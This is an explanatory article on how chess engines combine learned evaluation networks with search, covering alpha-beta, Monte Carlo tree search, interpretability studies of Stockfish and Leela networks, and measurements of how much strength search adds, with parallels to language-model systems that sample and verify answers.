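# Chess engines as a model for interpreting AI systems that combine a learned network with search

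## What are the parts of a chess engine and of a language-model system that searches?

A chess engine is a program that picks chess moves. Modern engines combine a neural network, trained on a very large number of positions, with a hand-written search program that plays out possible continuations on an internal board. The network takes one position at a time and quickly scores it or suggests moves. The search program selects which positions the network processes and uses the resulting scores, often millions of them, to choose a move.

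Many systems built on language models have a similar structure. For example, a model writes fifty attempts at a maths problem, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes and why it produces its outputs, has mostly looked at networks on their own. This is component-level inspection, which studies one learned network through its weights, its internal activity or its single outputs. System-level inspection follows the network, the search and any checking program as they run together. Chess is convenient for comparing the two because anyone can download a top engine, replace one part while holding the rest fixed, and play thousands of games to see what changed. The comparison also matters for safety, because if a system is misaligned, meaning that it consistently steers towards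 outcomes its designers or users did not intend, an inspector needs to know which part to examine.

### Evaluator, policy, search and Elo

An evaluator is a function that takes a position and returns a number for how good it is. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a simple one written by hand. It gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's, so +3 means that White is about a knight ahead. A position's static evaluation is the score an evaluator gives it before any search from that position.

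Shannon also pointed out that an engine with a perfect evaluator would hardly need to search. In the game of Nim, a simple rule on binary numbers determines who can win from any position, so a machine only has to check each legal move and play one that the rule marks as winning. Nobody knows such a rule for chess. Calculating every line to the end is also infeasible. With about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves per game, there are some 10^120 variations, and a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So engines look some way ahead and then estimate the score of the positions they reach.

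A policy is a function that gives each possible next move a probability. The search uses these probabilities to prioritise moves, but the policy does not evaluate the position itself. Search is the explicit procedure that generates alternatives, has them scored and combines the scores into a choice. Each position it examines is a node, and the search budget is the number of nodes or simulations the engine may use per decision.

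Engine developers measure playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the result. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which comes to about 76% for a lead of 200. A test that the Stockfish project published in August 2020 gives a feel for the scale. Over 60,000 fast games, a version of the engine with a neural evaluator won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543 against the version with the hand-written one. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo. Ratings only have meaning within the pool of players that produced them, so an engine's 3,500 and a grandmaster's 2,700 do not sit on quite the same ruler.

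### One evaluator, two different moves

Suppose White can play move A or move B. The evaluator scores the position after A at +3 and the position after B at 0. An engine that does no search plays A.

The engine now looks one reply further. The same evaluator scores the position following Black's best reply at −5 after A and +1 after B, so the engine plays B.

Move A captures a knight, worth 3 points, but leaves White's queen where Black can take it. White then loses 9 points for the queen and gets 1 back for better-placed pieces. Move B is a quiet move that turns out slightly better than it looked. The evaluator is the same in both cases, and its +3 was a fair description of the board right after the capture, since White was a knight ahead. Shannon used the same kind of case, a half-finished exchange of queens, to argue that static scores mean very little in the middle of a series of captures.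 He proposed following the captures to their end instead of adding more and more terms to the formula.

The rule behind the second decision is minimax. For each of White's moves, the engine finds the lowest score that Black can force, then chooses the move where that score is highest. In the example, the lowest scores are −5 for A and +1 for B, so it chooses B. A deeper search repeats these steps, taking the maximum at each White turn and the minimum at each Black turn, until the engine reaches its depth limit and applies the evaluator.

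### Alpha-beta search

Stockfish, an open-source engine and for years one of the strongest, uses a refined form of minimax called alpha-beta search. Stripped down, it works like this:

1. List the legal moves and put the most promising first.
2. Follow the first move, then the first reply to it, and so on down to a set depth.
3. At the bottom, play out any pending captures. This small extra search goes by the name of quiescence search. Then apply the evaluator.
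4. Carry the scores back up, taking maxima and minima in turn.
5. Skip every branch that can no longer affect the choice.

The last step gives the method its name and most of its speed. Suppose the engine examines B first, of the two moves above, and finds it worth +1. It then turns to A, and the first reply it tries is the queen capture, worth −5. It can stop there, because Black is free to take the queen, so none of Black's perhaps 29 other replies can make A worth more than −5 to White. If the engine had started with A, it would have had to examine all 30 replies before moving on. Move order therefore matters a great deal. With 30 moves per turn and a depth of four turns, plain minimax scores 810,000 final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 1,800. Engines get close to good ordering by searching to depth one, then two, then three, and using each round to sort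 the moves for the next.

Alpha-beta returns the same move as full minimax, only sooner. Stockfish also cuts branches using less strict rules that can change the move it chooses, several of which are listed in the project's glossary, *General terms*. Futility pruning drops quiet moves in a position that already scores well below what the side to move can get elsewhere, on the assumption that quiet moves seldom improve a position much. Late move reductions give a shallower search to moves that come low in the ordering. Other lines get extra depth, for instance when a king is in check. The "depth" that the engine reports is therefore a loop counter with no simple relation to how far it searched any given line.

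These rules are people's guesses about chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the Stockfish of that period in detail and notes that its reductions rely heavily on domain knowledge. A fair amount of Stockfish's chess knowledge is therefore in its search code, and studying a network would not reveal it. Stockfish has no learned policy and uses hand-written move-ordering rules instead.

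Since 2020, a small, very fast learned network has taken over position evaluation from Stockfish's hand-written formula, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a single such network. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) explains that the network supplies a quick approximate score at the end of each line of moves the search examines, about 50 million times a second on the hardware of the time. The version it describes had no input for whether a king could still castle, which did little harm because the search program applies the castling rules itself.

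### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in a 2017 paper, and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine based on the same design, use a much larger and slower network. For each position, the network returns a policy and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), with 0 for a draw. In 2017 AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, so its search had to be far more selective.

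AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs that played random games to the end from each new position; AlphaZero uses its network to estimate the position's value instead. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the search as a repeated loop that grows a tree of positions. Each pass, called a visit or simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that has not yet been expanded. The network evaluates that position and gives probabilities for the moves available there. The engine then carries the value back up the path, updating the average value and visit count at every node.

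Everything hangs on which move to follow at each step down. The engine takes the move m with the highest

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N(parent) / (1 + N(m))

where

- Q(m) is the average value of all positions reached so far through m, from the point of view of the side choosing;
- P(m) is the probability that the policy gave m when the network first evaluated the parent position;
- N(parent) is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises;
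- N(m) is the number of those visits that went through m;
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

Q steers the search towards moves that have done well. The second term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as m gets more visits. Suppose c is 2 and a position has had 100 visits. One move has P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. Another has P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The next visit goes to the second move, even though its average is lower and the policy gave it a sixth of the first move's probability.

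When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from only two visits could be luck. A move gets thousands of visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search continues.

The rule needs a starting Q for moves with no visits, which developers choose by hand. AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw. Lc0 uses the parent's average minus a penalty, on the assumption that moves the policy ranks low are probably worse. This small choice affects which positions the network evaluates.

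This search also ranks move B above move A from the earlier example, but it does so by averaging values over visits. Suppose the network values the position after A at 0.6 and the position after Black takes the queen at −0.8. The first visit to A gives it an average of 0.6. If the second visit follows the queen capture, the average drops to −0.1. The capture now looks excellent for Black, so nearly every later visit to A goes through it, and after ten visits A's average is about −0.66. B, which starts at 0 and rises gradually, overtakes A long before then. If the network's policy had given the queen capture a tiny probability, however, the early visits would have gone to harmless replies and A would have kept its good average for longer.

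Alpha-beta search keeps the highest or lowest score, while Monte Carlo tree search keeps an average. Silver and colleagues thought this explained why AlphaZero could make good use of a neural network, because errors in the network's scores tend to cancel in an average, while minimax can carry the largest error to the root of the tree. The argument is reasonable, but their paper does not test it separately. Stockfish's later success with a network inside alpha-beta search shows at least that averaging is not required.

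The network in these chess engines learns partly from search, so its static evaluation already reflects some search. During training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, with 800 simulations per move. Meanwhile, its network was trained for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. These steps moved the policy towards the visit proportions that the search had produced and the value towards the results of the games. Stockfish's first networks likewise learned from the scores of moderately deep searches, and its current one learned from positions that a Leela network has rescored.

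### The language-model counterparts

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it is a policy in the sense used above. Sampling one token after another produces an answer, and sampling again usually produces a different one. In these systems, the model that produces the candidate answers is called the generator.

Repeated sampling means running the generator many times on one question. If a model solves a problem on one try in twenty, and the tries are independent, then a hundred tries contain at least one correct solution more than 99% of the time. To find a correct solution among the tries, the system can use a verifier, which is a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. Some verifiers are exact, such as a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, or a test suite, which runs the code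 (though it covers only the cases that its writers thought of). Where no exact check exists, developers often train a reward model to predict human preference or correctness. Some reward models score finished answers, and others score each step of a solution.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to combine sampling and scoring. The generator produces n samples, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is a search one level deep that takes a maximum over the samples and has no opponent's moves to consider.

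Tree search also scores partial solutions and uses the remaining compute on the promising ones. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) calls this external planning, because a separate program runs the search and the model only fills in the steps. The paper contrasts it with internal planning, where the model works through possibilities in its own output. A familiar example of internal planning is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

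Their own experiments tested both versions in chess. They trained a language model of 2.7 billion parameters on game records in text form, so that it could list the legal moves in a position and estimate the winning chances of each. In the external version, an AlphaZero-style tree search called the model up to 2,000 times per move. In the internal version, they trained the model further on minimax trees written out as text, and it then wrote such a tree itself, in a single run, before naming a move. One position that they print is a real example similar to that of moves A and B. The model's first list ranks a move to the square d6 highest. After writing out the three best candidates one step further, the model, with the same weights, switches to a capture on g6, the only move that wins.

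The following table matches the parts. It is provisional.

| Job | Stockfish | AlphaZero and Lc0 | Language-model system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing options | Rules of chess plus hand-written move ordering | Policy | Generator |
| Scoring them | Evaluator network at the ends of lines | Value output of the same network | Reward model or exact checker |
| Unit of search | Node | Node, one per simulation | Sampled answer or partial solution |
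| Combining scores | Minimax with alpha-beta | Averages and visit counts | Best-of-n, or tree search |
| Search budget | Nodes or time | Simulations | Samples, or length of the chain of thought |
| Exact ground truth | Checkmate, draws, endgame tables | Checkmate and draws | Proof checker or tests, where they exist |
| Working inside the network's own output | None | None | Chain of thought |

The comparison looks weakest in the bottom two rows, because the answers to many questions people ask language models can't be checked exactly, and a chain of thought is both search and network.

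### Tools for looking inside a network

Most component-level work studies activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Three methods come up constantly.

To **probe** a network, a researcher records its activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier on them to predict a property of each input, such as whether a king is in check. If the classifier works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

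In **activation patching**, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the component carries information that the output depends on.

The **logit lens** is a method in which a researcher applies the network's final output layer to an earlier layer's activations. This gives a rough reading of the move or token the network would output if processing stopped there. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where in the network a choice forms.

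All three can be informative about a single pass through a single network. They might show in full detail why the evaluator in the two-move example scores the position after A at +3 and the position after B at 0, but the engine still plays B. If behaviour comes from the combination of network and search, what does studying one part tell us?

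## What do the networks inside chess engines encode?

Stockfish uses a small, shallow network that runs on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and needs a graphics card to run at a useful speed. Researchers have used probing and activation patching to study both networks.

### Two networks for two kinds of search

Stockfish uses a type of network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and developers brought it to Stockfish in 2020. Its input is a list of yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e4". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 14 has 45,056 inputs per side (64 king squares × 11 kinds of piece × 64 piece squares). There are eleven kinds of piece rather than twelve because the two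 kings share one. A board holds at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of each side's inputs are on at once.

Each input that is on adds its own column of 520 weights to a running total. Because this step is only addition, the engine can update the previous position's total instead of computing a new one. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the column for the old square and adds the column for the new one. This takes 1,040 operations per side, compared with 16,640 to recompute the total for a full board. Only a king move forces the engine to rebuild that side's total, since every input includes the king's square. A few very small layers then turn the totals into a score. Stockfish 14.1, which Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, has eight versions of these later layers and chooses among them based on how many pieces remain.

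Leela has no such shortcut and has to run its entire network again after a piece moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This version treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and its attention heads pass information between squares at every layer. Moving one piece can therefore change the activations on the whole board.

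A slow network would make alpha-beta search impractical. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second, most of them one move away from a position it has just scored. Monte Carlo tree search can use a slower network because it evaluates far fewer positions.

Even within Stockfish, speed and quality are finely balanced. In February 2026, Stockfish's developers doubled the width of the network's second layer from 16 numbers to 32. The wider network was no better in 189,184 fast games, with 49,649 wins and 49,635 losses, but it did better in 37,902 slower games, with 9,833 wins and 9,509 losses. A slower evaluator can be worth having when the engine has more time per move, so the developers' choice of network depends partly on the search around it.

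### Human concepts in Stockfish 14.1

Stockfish 14.1 contained both the old hand-written evaluator and a neural one, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two on the same positions. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela had generated. For each position, they computed both static evaluations and the 13 concept scores, such as material, mobility and king safety, that add up to the hand-written evaluation. They then fitted a weighted sum of the same scores to the network's output.

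Pálsson and Björnsson report that the 13 concepts together explain less than half of the variance in the network's scores, which is a poor fit. They calculated Shapley values to find out which concepts mattered most. A concept's Shapley value is the additional variance it explains, averaged over all possible combinations of the other concepts.

| Concept | Share for the network | Share for the hand-written evaluator |
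| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers scores in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (for example, a bonus for two bishops) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| The other six together | 0.009 | 0.026 |

Shapley values of this kind should add up to the variance that all the concepts explain together. The right-hand column adds up to 1, as it should, but the network's column adds up to 0.75, which does not fit with "less than half". Perhaps those two figures come from differently fitted models. Either way, no weighted sum of the 13 concepts can explain at least a quarter of the variation in the network's scores. Some of that variation could still reflect familiar chess knowledge, since a network can combine concepts in ways that a weighted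 sum can't, such as by giving king safety more weight while the queens are on the board.

A low score for a concept in such a table may mean only that the researchers defined the concept poorly, not that the network gives it little weight. King safety is an example. Its share for the network is less than a quarter of its share for the hand-written evaluator. But Pálsson and Björnsson also looked by hand at positions where the two evaluators disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. In those positions, the hand-written formula often overrated the danger of a queen or rook that could attack the king at once, and the network's scores were more realistic. They concluded that the network measures king safety in some better way that the old formula does not capture.

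In the same positions, the network's static evaluation often reflected forks (one piece attacking two), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even when these would take several moves to play out. The old evaluator needed a search to find them. This evidence comes from disagreements inspected by hand, so it doesn't show how often the network succeeds. The finding is plausible, though, because Stockfish's early networks were trained on search scores. If a fork wins a rook two moves later, the training score of the position before the fork already includes the rook.

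Pálsson and Björnsson also trained probes on the network's raw input and on the activations after its first layer. Every concept was easier for the probes to detect after the first layer. The probe's accuracy rose more than fourfold for "winnable", the second most important concept, but hardly changed for "space", one of the least important. In general, though, what a network represents only loosely matches what it uses. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson compared probing results with measures of concept importance and found them "only moderately correlated".

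### What has changed since Stockfish 14.1

The results for version 14.1 describe Stockfish as it was in 2021. Its developers removed the hand-written evaluator in 2023, so the current engine no longer contains both of the evaluators being compared. The network's inputs have also changed.

In Stockfish 14.1, the network's inputs described only where the pieces stood. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added "threat inputs". In a simplified definition from the developers' notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), an input for a pair of pieces is on when the first piece attacks the square of the second, so a knight fork turns on two inputs. The network now receives "the knight on e5 attacks the rook on f7" directly, whereas the older network had to compute it from the two pieces' locations.

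Developers have kept adjusting this list since then. They soon removed the inputs for attacks on kings. According to Next Chess Move's entry for 4 February 2026, this saved 13 MB and about 0.8 input updates per position, and the engine passed its tests for loss of strength. Next Chess Move also records that in April they added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns. In Stockfish 19, from September 2026, they removed more redundant threat inputs, added new ones for pairs of pawns, and dropped a second, smaller network that had underperformed in some positions.

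A probe for simple attacks would now succeed on the raw input, before the network had computed anything, so its success would mean something quite different than it would have in 2021. The older findings about threats and the Shapley values can't safely be carried over without being measured again.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network learned without human games, so any human concepts inside it are more surprising. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed the network for a range of concepts, including those in Stockfish's hand-written evaluator. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary, the network encoded many of them. Material appeared early in training, and subtler concepts came later. People learn chess in roughly the same order, but material is also the best simple predictor of who wins, so any learner might find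 it first.

McGrath and colleagues also found that the network's evaluation reflected some tactics. They attributed this to the network learning a policy and a value together, since a policy contains information about what will happen next. Learning a policy may help, but a network can learn some tactics without one. Stockfish's NNUE has no policy, and its scores still reflect forks and mating attacks.

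### Look-ahead inside Leela

Without search, using a single pass through the network, Leela plays well enough to earn a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network may have stored an enormous number of patterns, or it may work out some of the moves ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this look-ahead.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and kept those that the full network solved, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. Counting each player's turn separately, these are moves 1, 2 and 3. The researchers wanted to know whether anything about move 3 affects the network's choice of move 1.

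The first evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, choosing changes that affected Leela's output a great deal and the weaker network's very little. They then patched activations from the altered puzzle into Leela's processing of the original, one square and one layer at a time. As expected, the altered square mattered most in early layers, and the destination of move 1 mattered most in late layers. But in the middle layers, the destination of move 3 stood out. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the 61 squares other than these three averaged a reduction of only 0.55.

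The second line of evidence concerns the attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of move 3 to the destination of move 1. When the researchers set that single connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing all 4,095 of the head's other connections had a much smaller effect. They also found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then blocked the information leaving move 3's destination through the heads that matched the piece moved, such as the rook heads for a rook move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested it on, while blocking heads for other pieces did little.

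The researchers also trained a probe to predict the destination of move 3 from the network's activations, given the destination of move 1. It reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The patching and blocking results are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network's output depends on this information. All three results come from an unusual set of positions, though. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because White has sacrificed a piece there. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves along one line. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search.

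*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same question in the same network and also examines later moves. The results depend heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the destination square of move 1 and move 3 goes to a different square. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Move 5 has a clear influence in some arrangements and almost none in others. A probe can find the destination of move 7 only slightly better than in a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

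Cruz examined alternative lines on a separate set of 609 puzzles. Disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one continuation at a time.

In both papers, patching the squares of the opponent's replies has little direct effect, even though Cruz's probes can detect those replies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network contains a miniature chess engine, because minimax judges each move by the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They may be right, but an important part of look-ahead still lacks causal evidence.

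### Stored patterns or search?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user p.b., accepts these measurements but disputes their interpretation. It suggests that Leela may have learned multi-move patterns rather than a search algorithm. Recognising the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern would also depend on whether a rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt pattern recognition as well as calculation. Unfamiliar positions should distinguish the two explanations, because an algorithm would still work there but fewer stored patterns would apply.

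To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from real games and usually have solutions that are hard to guess. Filtering 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition left 1,895 with exactly one winning move. If Leela's network picks the right move because it has found a forced mate, the win probability it also outputs should be close to 100%.

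The network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its average win probability was only about 40% on the mates it solved and about 30% on those it didn't. The length of the mate made no difference to the win probability. The network solved long mates more often than short ones, although a search would find short mates more easily. When White was far behind in material, the win probability fell to almost zero, even on problems where the network chose the correct first move.

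Jenner replied in the comments that many of these problems are probably too hard for the network, which then finds the first move because it looks natural. To avoid such cases, his team had filtered out puzzles that a weak network could solve. He also agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The post concedes that the results would fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the two are sharply distinct.

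Cruz's results can support either side. The mechanisms change with the arrangement of squares, which makes them look like a collection of specialised tricks, but the same head in layer 12 helps with moves 3, 5 and 7, which looks more general. A cleaner test would need control over the training data, as p.b. points out. Researchers could, for example, remove a particular tactic from training and see whether the network still finds it. There is good evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves in some sharp tactical positions, but no good estimate yet of how often it does so in ordinary games.

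### What happens to human concepts in deeper layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a third network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Their best method detected the concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15.

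They also prepared 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions. For example, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. Their measurements are useful but don't fully support this conclusion. The last layers only have to produce a move, so information about the centre may disappear there because the network has already used it. Cruz found that information about future moves in Leela also dropped sharply in the last layer, and attributed this to the output needing mainly the next move. The Chess960 result is ambiguous too, since a probe can fail on new positions because the probe itself generalises badly.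 Probes trained only on Chess960 positions had little data to learn from, because there were only 40 positions per concept. The measurements do show that whether an inspector finds control of the centre represented in the network will depend on the layer.

### How much board understanding is this?

It is fair to say that these networks understand the board if understanding means turning the placement of the pieces into useful information about material, pawns, the king and some short tactics. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed the activations and the network's choice of move changed too, as with Leela on tactical puzzles. For most strategic concepts, the only evidence comes from probes and fitted formulas, and Pálsson's thesis is a reason to be cautious about both the concepts a probe finds and the ones it misses.

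None of this is evidence that a network has worked out what happens after a move the way a search program does. The Leela network in these studies learned from the tree searches of an earlier model, so a single pass is something like a quick estimate of what a search would find. That estimate can be rough, as in the composed problems, where the network chooses the right first move in a forced mate but gives only a 40% chance of winning.

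## How much of an engine's strength comes from the network and how much from search?

One way to measure what search adds is to switch off a trained engine's search and see how well it still plays. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) does this with a small AlphaZero-style engine, which has a network of 6.32 million parameters and was trained in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics cards. Without search, the engine plays the move its policy gives the highest probability. Each rating below comes from 100 games against Stockfish 13, whose search had a fixed node limit.

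| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The same network plays at about club level without search and well above any human with 100,000 simulations, which take an estimated five seconds or less. The gap between the two versions is 1,593 Elo points. If the Elo formula held across a gap that large, the version without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the version with 100,000 simulations.

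Half of the gain comes from the first 100 simulations, and the last tenfold increase adds only 137 points, probably partly because a deeper search has fewer mistakes left to correct. In the matches behind the table, Braun's engine also drew 56 games out of 100 at the largest budget, compared with 24 without search, which left fewer decisive games to reflect an improvement. The gains for individual steps are also imprecise. At 100 simulations, the engine's estimated rating was 2,456 in a match against Stockfish 13 limited to 10,000 nodes, but 2,328 when the limit was 5,000.

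Braun also trained a "student" network, 13 times smaller than the full one at about 470,000 parameters, on positions and search results stored during self-play. Its rating was 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000. The full network reaches about 2,873 with 1,000 simulations, so a hundred times more search roughly made up for the smaller network.

The gain from search varies a lot between projects. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, a gap of more than 2,100 points. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a paper posted on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, reports a much smaller gap in chess. A fixed network of 3.45 million parameters rose from 2,448 without search to 2,734 with 800 simulations and 2,967 with 12,800. That network had learned from 394 million positions with Stockfish evaluations, so it may have had less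 left to gain from search.

But some of the difference could come from measurement. Alsakka's ratings have errors of around 100 points, and games against an earlier set of opponents gave the network without search a rating of about 2,150. In the same project, a modified search seemed to match the ordinary one while running 4.8 times faster. When Alsakka played the two against each other over thousands of games, the modified search was about 200 Elo weaker at equal simulations.

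### What does one node buy?

Braun's ratings rely on a calibration by Meloni (2021). *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports more than 110,000 games with engines limited to a fixed number of nodes per move. Leela was rated above 2,200 with one node and about 3,000 with 100. Stockfish 13 needed just under 1,000 nodes to beat a good club player and just under 100,000 to beat Fruit, an older engine rated about 2,830.

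This does not mean that Leela's search is better, because at equal node counts Leela uses far more computation, most of it inside the network. A node in Leela's search involves a pass through a large network, and Meloni found the search about a thousand times slower than Stockfish's.

The first few nodes of search can also add almost no strength. Mike (2019), in *Leela vs Stockfish*, played Leela against Stockfish 10 to find the node counts at which they were equally strong. Leela with one node was about as strong as Stockfish with 4,500. With ten nodes, it matched Stockfish with about 4,900, and with 100 nodes, about 56,000. These are estimates from short matches, but the lack of progress between one and ten nodes has a plausible explanation. Kevin Kirkpatrick pointed out in the same discussion that Leela's default settings give unvisited moves a large penalty. Leela's developers had tuned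 that penalty for long searches. In the starting position, the search visited the policy's top move, e4, twelve times before it visited d4 once. With ten nodes, Leela would therefore usually play the policy's top move.

### Strong play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without a search program. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the scores. To choose a move, the system runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score.

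Against humans on Lichess, it earned a blitz rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it got only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape.
- The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably.

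The system also had a little help from search in won positions. The network gives many winning moves nearly the same top score, so without search the system can switch between plans and fail to finish the game. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers ran Stockfish and, if its evaluation matched, used its choice among the five.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. Those ratings come from a pool of engines, so the gap between them and the transformer's 2,895 doesn't measure the value of search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, where all the programs played each other, the transformer was 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had produced its training scores.

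The transformer comes closer to the searching engines on puzzles than in games. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%), yet it finished 171 Elo behind AlphaZero in the tournament. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a fine-tuned network still solved 83.1% of a set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the network it started from. Games also contain many quiet positions where the main task is to avoid mistakes, which puzzles do not test.

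Even ratings from games can rank two systems in the wrong order. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the chess model ChessLFM's rating rises from 1,687 to 2,001 when it uses its own search, which takes about 30 times as long per move. Two networks that don't search, rated 1,890 and 1,903, still beat ChessLFM with search in direct matches. All these ratings came from games against Stockfish, and results against one opponent do not always predict results against another.

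### Why no single split is right

Suppose an engine team has a weak network and a strong one, and tests each with and without search. The numbers here are invented:

| | No search | With search | Gain from search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak network | 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| Strong network | 1,600 | 2,700 | 1,100 |
| Gain from the strong network | 600 | 300 | |

Going from the weak network alone to the strong network with search adds 1,700 points. If the team improves the network first, the network accounts for 600 points and search for 1,100. If it adds search first, search accounts for 1,400 and the network for 300. The final engine is the same either way, so the split depends on the order of the changes.

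The difference arises because the network and the search can correct some of the same mistakes, so whichever is improved second has fewer left to correct. In the earlier example of moves A and B, a strong network might already give A a low score because White's queen is in danger. A search would reveal the same danger by playing out the capture.

Averaging over the two orders gives 450 points for the network and 1,250 for search. These are Shapley values, the same kind of average that the study of Stockfish 14.1 used for its chess concepts. The average weights both orders equally, but a practical decision usually depends on only one of them. A better network is worth 300 points to a team that already has search, and 600 to someone who wants to run the network on a phone without search.

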